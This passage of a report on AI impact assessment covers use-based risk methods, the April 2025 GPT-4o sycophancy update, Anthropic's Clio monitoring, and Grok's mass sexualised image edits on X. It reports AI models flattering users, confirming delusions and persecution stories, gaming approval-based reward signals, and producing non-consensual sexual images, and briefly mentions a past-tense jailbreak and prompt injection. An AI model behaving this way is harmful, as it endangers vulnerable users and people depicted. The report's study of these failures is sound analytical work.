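Heidy Khlaaf later criticised this method herself. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, she argued that it was unclear how to apply the earlier analysis across many applications, and that its hazard sources were too general for a systematic search. She proposed borrowing from automated driving the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as motorways in clear weather. Mock and colleagues, who made the same comparison with cars, thought it practically impossible to write such a description for a foundation model. Khlaaf's answer is to assess each intended use separately.

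Her descriptions have five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem enters, protected characteristics such as age or race, and the organisation's assets. The assessor goes through the combinations and asks what could go wrong in each. For example, the combination of health, end users, training data and race leads the assessor to consider a program that recognises skin cancer from photographs. The program may miss cancers in patients with darker skin if its training data contain too few pictures of darker skin. A developer can test for this by comparing error rates on different skin tones, but wouldn't know which test to run from an entry that read only "bias".

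This takes a lot of work for a general model. Khlaaf lists 17 application areas and 19 protected characteristics, which makes 323 pairs before the assessor considers the other three categories. She calls the evaluation of general models without an operating domain "intractable" because they have so many applications and therefore risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements. No standard assessment exists for a generic vehicle that might fly, float or drive.

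Without a defined domain, neither the maker nor the user of a general chat assistant can tell when they have reached a situation that nobody has checked, because no request is clearly outside the approved conditions. If engineers have approved a car for motorways in clear weather, by contrast, a snowy city street is clearly outside those conditions. Nor can anyone say what share of the possible situations the assistant's tests have covered. This is already hard for ordinary safety-critical AI, according to *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), because there are so many situations and no agreed way to define coverage.

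OpenAI could have partly defined a domain for Codex. The 2022 analysis listed the use of Codex for non-programming tasks as a hazard, and suggested detecting it by checking whether the model's answers contained code. This would have enforced a boundary, but one that still included software for both the bakery and the missile. A company can set a narrower boundary, such as software for small shops, and assess that use properly. But it would then no longer be selling a general model, the same problem Boine and Rolnick found with the EU's high-risk rules.

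### Questionnaires for a chosen use

IBM's framework identifies which known risks apply to a use that somebody has already chosen. Piorkowski and colleagues took five risks from IBM's catalogue and asked five researchers, one of them a co-author, when each risk could arise. The researchers came up with 14 conditions, which the team turned into questions. At that rate, a catalogue of 1,000 risks would need about 2,800 conditions.

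The questions form three questionnaires. Suppose a tourist attraction wants a chatbot for its visitor centre. In the first questionnaire, the project owner states what problem the chatbot solves, who will use it and whether people will type their own messages. Visitors will type their own messages, and someone malicious could use one to make the model ignore its instructions, so the framework marks this attack as a potential risk. For the second questionnaire, a data scientist checks the model's documentation to see whether its developer removed offensive material from the training data. If the documentation doesn't mention this, Piorkowski and colleagues recommend marking offensive output as a potential risk too. The last questionnaire covers whether the model's licence allows the use. Reviewers then decide which potential risks matter.

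This is practical because the project owner doesn't have to read a whole catalogue or know much about AI. It also makes missing documentation count against the model. But visitors may use the chatbot for other purposes. A man who feels unwell on the tour might ask it whether he can take a second heart tablet, and a questionnaire about helping tourists will cover that use only if the project owner thinks of it.

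The framework covers only risks that belong to a part of the AI system, such as the model or its training data. Piorkowski and colleagues deliberately leave out effects on jobs, communities and the environment, and advise organisations to use other methods for these. The 2022 analysis of Codex was broader in this respect. The IBM team demonstrated their framework only with the visitor centre, so it is unknown whether project owners would find more risks with it than without it.

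### Asking a language model for uses

The project owner could ask a language model what else people might do with the chatbot. Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on facial recognition in *ExploreGen*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a list of 46 areas of life and asked it for uses in each, including the purpose, who would run the system and whom it would affect. GPT-4 produced 138 uses and classified eight of them as unlikely, such as tracking people's carbon footprints.

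To check the list, Herdel and colleagues read 97 publications from two computer science libraries and found 75 uses of facial recognition. GPT-4's list contained 72 of them, or 96%, but this figure includes loose matches, and the researchers said that covering every possible use is "practically unattainable". One of the three missing uses was a pair of smart glasses that shows the wearer the names and social media activity of people nearby. These glasses are probably among the most intrusive uses on either list, yet missing them lowers the share found by only 1.3 percentage points.

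The researchers searched 3 million scientific papers and found no mention of 16 of the listed uses, such as identifying illegal loggers or checking the identities of asylum seekers. They also showed the uses to 12 developers and 13 compliance experts, and most of the uses were unfamiliar to both groups. The compliance experts found the tool directly useful. The developers were less sure, partly because somebody else usually decides the use before they start work.

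GPT-4 also sorted the uses by their risk level under the EU AI Act. Three compliance experts saw these labels before they answered, and their majority view matched GPT-4's in 94.5% of cases. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, and Herdel and colleagues suspect that some simply accepted the label. GPT-4 labelled 76 of the 138 uses (55%) as high-risk or prohibited, while developers who had not seen the labels considered most uses only slightly to moderately risky for society.

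Other tools generate examples of possible harms. One, AHA!, writes short stories about how a system might hurt particular groups. According to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), such examples are meant to broaden the range of consequences that developers consider. In *Farsight* (2024), 42 participants described harms themselves or chose them from a language model's suggestions, which produced 895 different harms. Three raters then judged how likely and how severe each was. They scored the likelihood of one suggested harm, an email summariser leaking data from other users' emails, at 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

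Such ratings measure whether a harm sounds plausible, and the raters disagreed about that. The ratings provide no evidence of whether the harm later occurred.

### Comparing predictions with recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of the risks that experts describe with the harms that journalists report. The researchers collected 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the platform Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only the standard template text. The researchers compared the risks described in the other sections with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 real incidents. The table shows what share of each collection fell into five of their seven categories.

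| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Excessive reliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and technical failures together made up 81% of the risks developers described but 51% of the incidents. Developers rarely mentioned fraud. Rao and colleagues suggest that malicious use is hard to anticipate because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. This fits the Codex case, where the team could test how the model responded to a programmer's mistake but had to imagine what a criminal might want from it. Researchers were more interested in harm to society, which the incidents can underrepresent because it takes longer to appear and seldom makes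 the news.

But these percentages are weak evidence about coverage. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents, or about 130. A single entry with that name would cover them all, but would make up only 0.1% of a list of 967 risks. An entry can also be too vague to be useful. One developer of a video-generating model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". Criminals might use such a model for deepfake scams, but the entry doesn't mention scams. Many of the incidents were also older than the lists, so even a perfect match would not prove that anyone had predicted them.

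Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) come closer to testing prediction in *RiskLens*. Their tool looks for past incidents that might recur with a new product. For an email marketing service, it suggested a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. Tang and colleagues trained it on products and incidents up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. For 128 of these products (85.3%), its suggestion was judged more relevant than one from a simpler program that compared descriptions.

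The judge was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which had also supplied the relevance scores for training the tool. In an earlier round, it agreed with a human rater on 86% of 50 sampled comparisons, so its judgements were reasonable. But it judged only whether an old incident was relevant to a new product, and nobody checked whether the email service later sent any phishing emails.

None of these studies tested predictions directly, which would mean listing a product's predicted uses on the day of its release, waiting two years, and counting how many of the harms that followed came from uses on the list. The result would also depend on which harms the researchers collected. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, more than a third of the incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside a well-known list of security risks, including discriminatory hiring tools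 and mistaken facial recognition. The paper attributes this to its broad search for incidents rather than to a fault in the list, which was only meant to cover weaknesses in language models.

Public databases also miss harms that nobody reports, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges. A list could therefore closely match the harms reported in the news and still miss those that victims can't see, such as the bank's biased scores.

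Some researchers start with incidents instead of theory. *RealHarm* (2025) contains 136 examples, drawn from a review of more than 700 incidents, and argues that theoretical lists may overlook risks that emerge only in real use. Starting with incidents helps keep far-fetched harms out of an assessment, but it works less well for new kinds of product, such as a new type of AI agent, which has no incidents to learn from yet. Agents made up 1% of the products in Tang and colleagues' original collection and 18% of those they added later.

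### Why a longer list is not enough

An assessor with a list of 138 uses will probably think of more harms than one with a list of ten, and a language model can produce the longer list in minutes. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the list doesn't show how many uses it leaves out.

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, letting them go, and later catching another batch. If 96% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 96% of all the fish. The same calculation for ExploreGen would give facial recognition about 138 ÷ 0.96 = 144 uses in total, which is absurdly few. The method requires two independent catches, but GPT-4 learned from a huge collection of human writing that may well have included some of the same papers. Uses that nobody has written about are likely to be missing from both lists.

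Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that testing before release cannot reveal every way in which a general-purpose system will fail, because its uses are so diverse, and they warn of "unknown unknowns" that nobody is considering yet. Assessors can also miss failures in uses they did predict. For example, researchers got past the safety training of some models just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. An assessor could have predicted and tested the original request and still missed the past-tense version.

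These lists also usually treat each use separately. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), for example, prompts a language model to name one risk of one use, in fewer than ten words, under one of six fixed headings. An assessor can repeat this for hundreds of uses without learning how they affect each other.

The security hole from the Codex analysis shows why that matters. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same coding assistant, and each correctly estimates a 1% yearly chance of a serious break-in through a flaw in its code. If the flaws are unrelated, about ten companies will be broken into each year, and a year with 100 break-ins is practically impossible. If the assistant has given them all the same flaw, there may be no break-ins for decades and then 1,000 in a single year. As with the ten supermarkets' ranking tools, no company's own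 assessment would reveal the difference. The assistant's maker could discover the shared flaw by testing the code its model repeatedly suggests, but listing more separate uses won't lead it to run that test.

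## A harm found only after release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with its users far too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". It also fuelled users' anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong, so outsiders can see which tests it ran and why those tests didn't stop the release.

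### Why the tests did not stop the release

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

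The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

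Before the release, OpenAI checked the new version in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
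| A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process.

Staff noticed the problem before the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and flatter the user, and opened a messaging channel to discuss sycophancy. Because the testers had only an impression to offer, OpenAI relied on the figures from the A/B test and released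 the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor guide because it measured approval, which a sycophantic model is good at getting. It was probably also too small to reveal rare harm. Suppose 10,000 people try a new version, and the share who show signs of a mental health crisis in a week rises from 0.07% to 0.1%. That is ten people instead of seven, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, the same rise would mean 500,000 people instead of 350,000.

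### The use that OpenAI underestimated

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". The company had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. It promised to make this use a more meaningful part of its safety work.

The use was already known, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 OpenAI's staff were worried about Replika, a companion app that then ran on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the underlying model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In November 2023, Snap's assessment of My AI, which also runs on OpenAI's technology, listed teenagers' reliance on it for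 emotional support. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because unhappy people use it more.

OpenAI could have listed emotional support as a use, and an ordinary impact assessment would have led assessors to the right questions. The affected people would include teenagers and people prone to delusions. One obvious harm is that the assistant confirms a false and frightening belief. An assessor could write 500 conversations in which the user is convinced that the neighbours are spying on him, and run them on the old and new versions. If the old version agreed with the user in 10% of them and the new one in 30%, the testers who sensed a problem would have had a figure to support their concern.

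Such tests were feasible. Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022. By October 2025 OpenAI had a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, on which GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, gave acceptable answers only 27% of the time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update raised this to 92%. The company used the same definitions of a good answer for training and for grading, so some of this gain may come from training the model to fit the test. Clinicians who compared the two models in difficult mental health conversations found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, a more modest but probably more reliable result.

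Besides listing the use, somebody would have had to repeat the tests for every version, as with the bank whose supplier changes the model. That includes even an update like this one, which OpenAI considered fairly subtle and did not announce in advance.

People also drift from one use to another. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, signed up in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025, before the HH update, he began talking to ChatGPT about suicide, and died in April. An assessment of homework help would not have covered those conversations. A short test might also have missed the danger, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

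Capability tests did not cover the problem either. OpenAI's tests for frontier risks looked for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or creating biological weapons, but flattery requires no advanced ability. Its safety tests mostly assumed a malicious user, but here the user was at risk. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had also dropped mass manipulation from the risks it tests for before release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Even a test for mass manipulation might not have helped, because it would concern influence over many people rather than a chatbot agreeing with one person's delusion. A test of the model's behaviour, like Anthropic's, would have been more useful and would not have required knowing every use.

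### Measuring distress among users

In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In October the company published its first estimates of the share of users showing signs of such distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

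| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The conversion for suicidal planning is 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

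OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these estimates considerably. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A program that detects 90% of them, but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The total of 1,629 people, or 0.16%, is more than twice the true share. Even clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

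The estimates also can't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have received good advice. OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, and it has published no comparable figure for April.

The version that OpenAI restored in April, called GG, was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated at the time. It remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the problem was wider than one bad update, but they are not enough to estimate how common such crises were.

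The lawsuits have not settled that question either. Raine's parents sued in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. California's courts later grouped the claims over GPT-4o into one proceeding, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families. By 1 December 2026 it included 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products.

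A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October eight American states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent. These are allegations, but the lawsuits may force OpenAI to disclose more about what it knew before each release.

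### Finding uses in real conversations

The case suggests a different order of work, in which a provider first observes how people use its model and then writes an assessment for each important use that appears. Real conversations can supply much of the information missing from the chat company's form, such as how often people ask about a divorce and how the model responds.

Nobody can read millions of private conversations, and users would object if someone tried. Anthropic's answer is a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. Suppose a woman asks Claude, Anthropic's assistant, how to tell her sister that she isn't coming to the wedding. Clio processes the conversation in four steps:

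1. A language model writes a short description without names or other private details, such as "asks for help with a difficult message to a relative".
2. Another program turns the description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the conversations accordingly.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details.
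4. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, which an analyst can search on a kind of map.

For ordinary research, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such summaries can leak private information, gives a minimum of 50 conversations per group as an example.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to run Clio after every update.

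Clio can also find harms that no single conversation reveals. With it, Anthropic discovered many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. Each request was allowed on its own, but the accounts were automated and belonged to a network producing spam. When Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer, in October 2024, it used Clio to look for problems that its risk analysis had not predicted. For such safety work, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group size and can trace results back to accounts.

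### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for a problem similar to GPT-4o's in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They searched for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because they usually couldn't see what the user did next.

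A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and Clio grouped descriptions of the worrying ones. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The severe forms of the other two problems were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

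The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average across all uses therefore hides the higher rates in some subjects, which is a good reason to assess uses separately once a provider knows what they are.

Some of the patterns would be hard to predict from a list of uses. Some users went well beyond harmless-sounding "help with writing a message": they had Claude write every message in a romance, over 50 to 100 exchanges, and appeared to send them word for word. A few came back and expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in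 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

The study also helps explain why OpenAI's A/B test failed. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A provider that monitors only ratings could therefore mistake the harm for success.

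The figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error could mean labelling a moderate case severe. The study covers one company's assistant and examines each conversation separately, so it would miss dependence that builds up over months. The rates in the rated sample rose during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the people who leave ratings had changed. They also chose the three kinds of disempowerment before using Clio to find patterns within them.

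### The limits of monitoring

The most serious drawback of monitoring is that somebody has to be harmed first. Users noticed HH's flattery within a weekend because it was ridiculous, but the private delusions took months to come to light. Altman had received strange emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe. If OpenAI had been searching conversations for distress then, it might have recognised the problem before it released HH. Monitoring can protect later users if the provider turns each discovery into a test for the next version. OpenAI did this by adding sycophancy, and later emotional reliance, to its pre-release tests. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, which would expose fewer people.

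The provider also holds the data and decides what to look for. In spring 2025, OpenAI had the conversations but was searching them for other things. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the rating model, so another company could repeat the study, but an outsider without the conversations cannot check the rates. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from publishing such data. Their published results exclude business customers, so a bank that scores loan applicants would not appear in them.

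Giving outsiders the conversations would also raise privacy concerns. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of letting "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A regulator could instead ask a provider to run an agreed search and report the totals, but the regulator would still have to trust the provider to run the search properly.

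Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse, because a harm that happens only once leaves no pattern to find. OpenAI faces a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it could not have known his plans. Clio groups conversations by topic, which would be unlikely to have singled him out.

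In such cases, a provider has to check conversations one at a time. OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it can alert parents if a child seems to be planning self-harm. But false alarms matter more here than in a statistical estimate. In the invented example of a million users, 999 of the 1,629 people flagged showed no real signs of psychosis or mania. That might be acceptable if the program only suggests a helpline, but much less so if it calls the police.

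## Assessing harm to society: Grok on X and the Digital Services Act

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. Unlike the people harmed by ChatGPT's flattery, who had chosen to use ChatGPT, most of the people in the photos hadn't asked Grok for anything. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already covered this kind of harm. It requires the largest online platforms to assess how their services affect society, so the assessment doesn't have to start from one use of one system.

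### What very large platforms must assess

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Like the AI Act, the DSA calls the risks they must assess "systemic", but it lists these risks instead of defining the term. Article 34 has four kinds:

1. the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
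3. negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
4. negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

These risks can come from the design of the service, from its "related systems" or from how people use it. The platform must examine how its recommender system chooses what users see, as well as its content moderation, its terms of use and their enforcement, its selection of advertisements and its handling of data. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example by fake accounts. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.

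A platform must do all this at least once a year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. If it doesn't, it can face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The bank in the earlier example assessed one kind of decision, each about one applicant. A platform has to assess the effect of its whole service on a population, and the same post can do very different amounts of harm depending on how the service is designed. Suppose a false post persuades one in 10,000 readers to refuse a vaccine. If 500 people read it, it will probably persuade nobody. If the recommender system shows it to 20 million people, it will persuade about 2,000.

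Some harms come from how a platform presents posts, and an assessor who checked the posts one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode", Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the findings "entirely meritless". The Commission has since also objected to the recommender system's "rabbit hole effect", according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

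### Millions of images in nine days

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) says that X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to posts. Grok also has its own account on X. A user can reply to a stranger's photo, mention Grok and ask it to change the picture, and Grok posts the result publicly.

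Requests for Grok to undress people in images grew during December 2025. On 31 December, Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each estimated how many were sexual. Bouchaud (2026) had already analysed a slightly earlier sample in *Grok Unleashed*, for AI Forensics, a European research organisation.

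| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 random images from 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January |
| Method | One AI model found women, another judged whether the image was sexual; people checked a selection | AI-assisted classification | Google's Gemini model; a check of 100 images by hand |
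| Share | At least 41% showed sexualised women | 65% showed sexualised men, women or children | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Projected total | 1.8 million | 3 million | None |
| Children | No estimate | 101 sexualised images | 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal attire |

The estimates agree that a very large share of the images were sexual, but the number of sexual images of children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 such images in its sample of 20,000 and projected that rate onto a total of 4.6 million, the figure given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This gives about 23,000 (101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000). Because the sample contained so few of these images, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Bouchaud's rate was about a third of CCDH's, though the dates and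 definitions differ and most of Bouchaud's sample predates the peak. The difficulty of telling a girl of 17 from a woman of 19 in a generated picture probably matters more than the sampling error.

The estimates also don't show how many of the people pictured had consented, or how many lived in the EU. Some users asked for pictures of themselves. But Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok, for any purpose, the user had not written the original post. In one case, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then asked for degrading and sexual versions, and Grok produced them.

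X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January. A week later it announced that Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 14 January. If X could do that in two weeks under pressure, it could probably have done much of it before the launch. The restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

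### Three risk reports without Grok

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA mentioned Grok. They did discuss generative AI, and AI Forensics found that X had acknowledged it as a significant source of risk for illegal content, disinformation and fundamental rights. Even so, one of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls sufficient.

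At least one of those controls could not have worked against Grok. X compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. This can catch a copy of an old picture, but not a new picture made by Grok, which is not in any database. X also labels manipulated media so that they don't deceive anyone. A label is useful on a fake speech by a president, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake picture of her in a bikini. An assessor who had named Grok in the report and checked each control against it would probably have noticed both problems quickly.

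The use was also foreseeable. xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, and other companies already offered tools for undressing people in photos. AI Forensics points out that users could simply ask Grok, without having to trick it. Anyone with a photo on X could be affected, and the harm to individuals was obvious. So the case is weak evidence that use-specific assessments can't work. An ordinary assessment of "editing other people's photos in public replies" would have led to the right questions, if X had written one. Vergnolle cites internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, so there may not have been enough staff to write it.

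Tests in an assessment of the model alone could have shown that Grok would undress people in images on request, but not that the photos would come from X or that the results would appear under the victim's own post, in front of her friends.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok. The Commission is also examining whether X was required to send it a separate report on Grok's functions before launching them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The second question matters more for impact assessments in general, because the answer will help define which new AI functions a platform must assess in advance.

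The investigation was still open in early December 2026. In a separate case over other breaches, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 and accepted its proposed remedies in July 2026, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports. National authorities had moved just as quickly at first. France opened an investigation on 2 January and California on 14 January, while Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), began an investigation on 12 January and published an update in October. None of these investigations is known to have produced a final decision on X's risk assessment.

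Part of the dispute will be about the meaning of "related systems". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and the three variants of Grok, and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system. On that reading, X had no right to leave Grok out of its risk report. AI Forensics considers Grok's own app and website to be outside the DSA at present. If so, a company can make its platform's risk report look better by moving a harmful function to a separate app.

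### When a risk becomes systemic

Hacker and colleagues derive four criteria for deciding which of these harms count as systemic from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The criteria are the scale and scope of the damage, harm to a group beyond the sum of the individual harms, harm that may be irreversible, and complexity, which lets a failure spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

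Grok meets all four fairly clearly. The harm involved millions of images. Copies can survive after X deletes a post, so some of the harm is permanent. The number of requests also jumped after a single post by Musk, and no assessor could have predicted the timing.

Altering some women's photos can harm women as a group. Suppose that a million women in a country post photos of themselves, and that Grok alters the photos of 10,000. If 5% of the other 990,000 then stop posting, another 49,500 women have withdrawn slightly from public life. They have no altered image to report, and an assessment that counted only the 10,000 would miss them. These numbers are invented, and an assessor would have to find the real ones with surveys before and after the launch.

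Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which AI can cause systemic harm:

| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Many organisations depend on it and share its faults | A biased language model affects hiring, lending and content moderation together |
| Several models | Separate models fail in the same way or set each other off | Trading programs with similar training data all react alike in a crisis |
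| Model with platform | The platform spreads or reinforces what the model produces | Grok on X |
| Model with institution | A public body or company builds the model into important decisions | Police send patrols to areas that past records, biased by earlier patrols, mark as dangerous |

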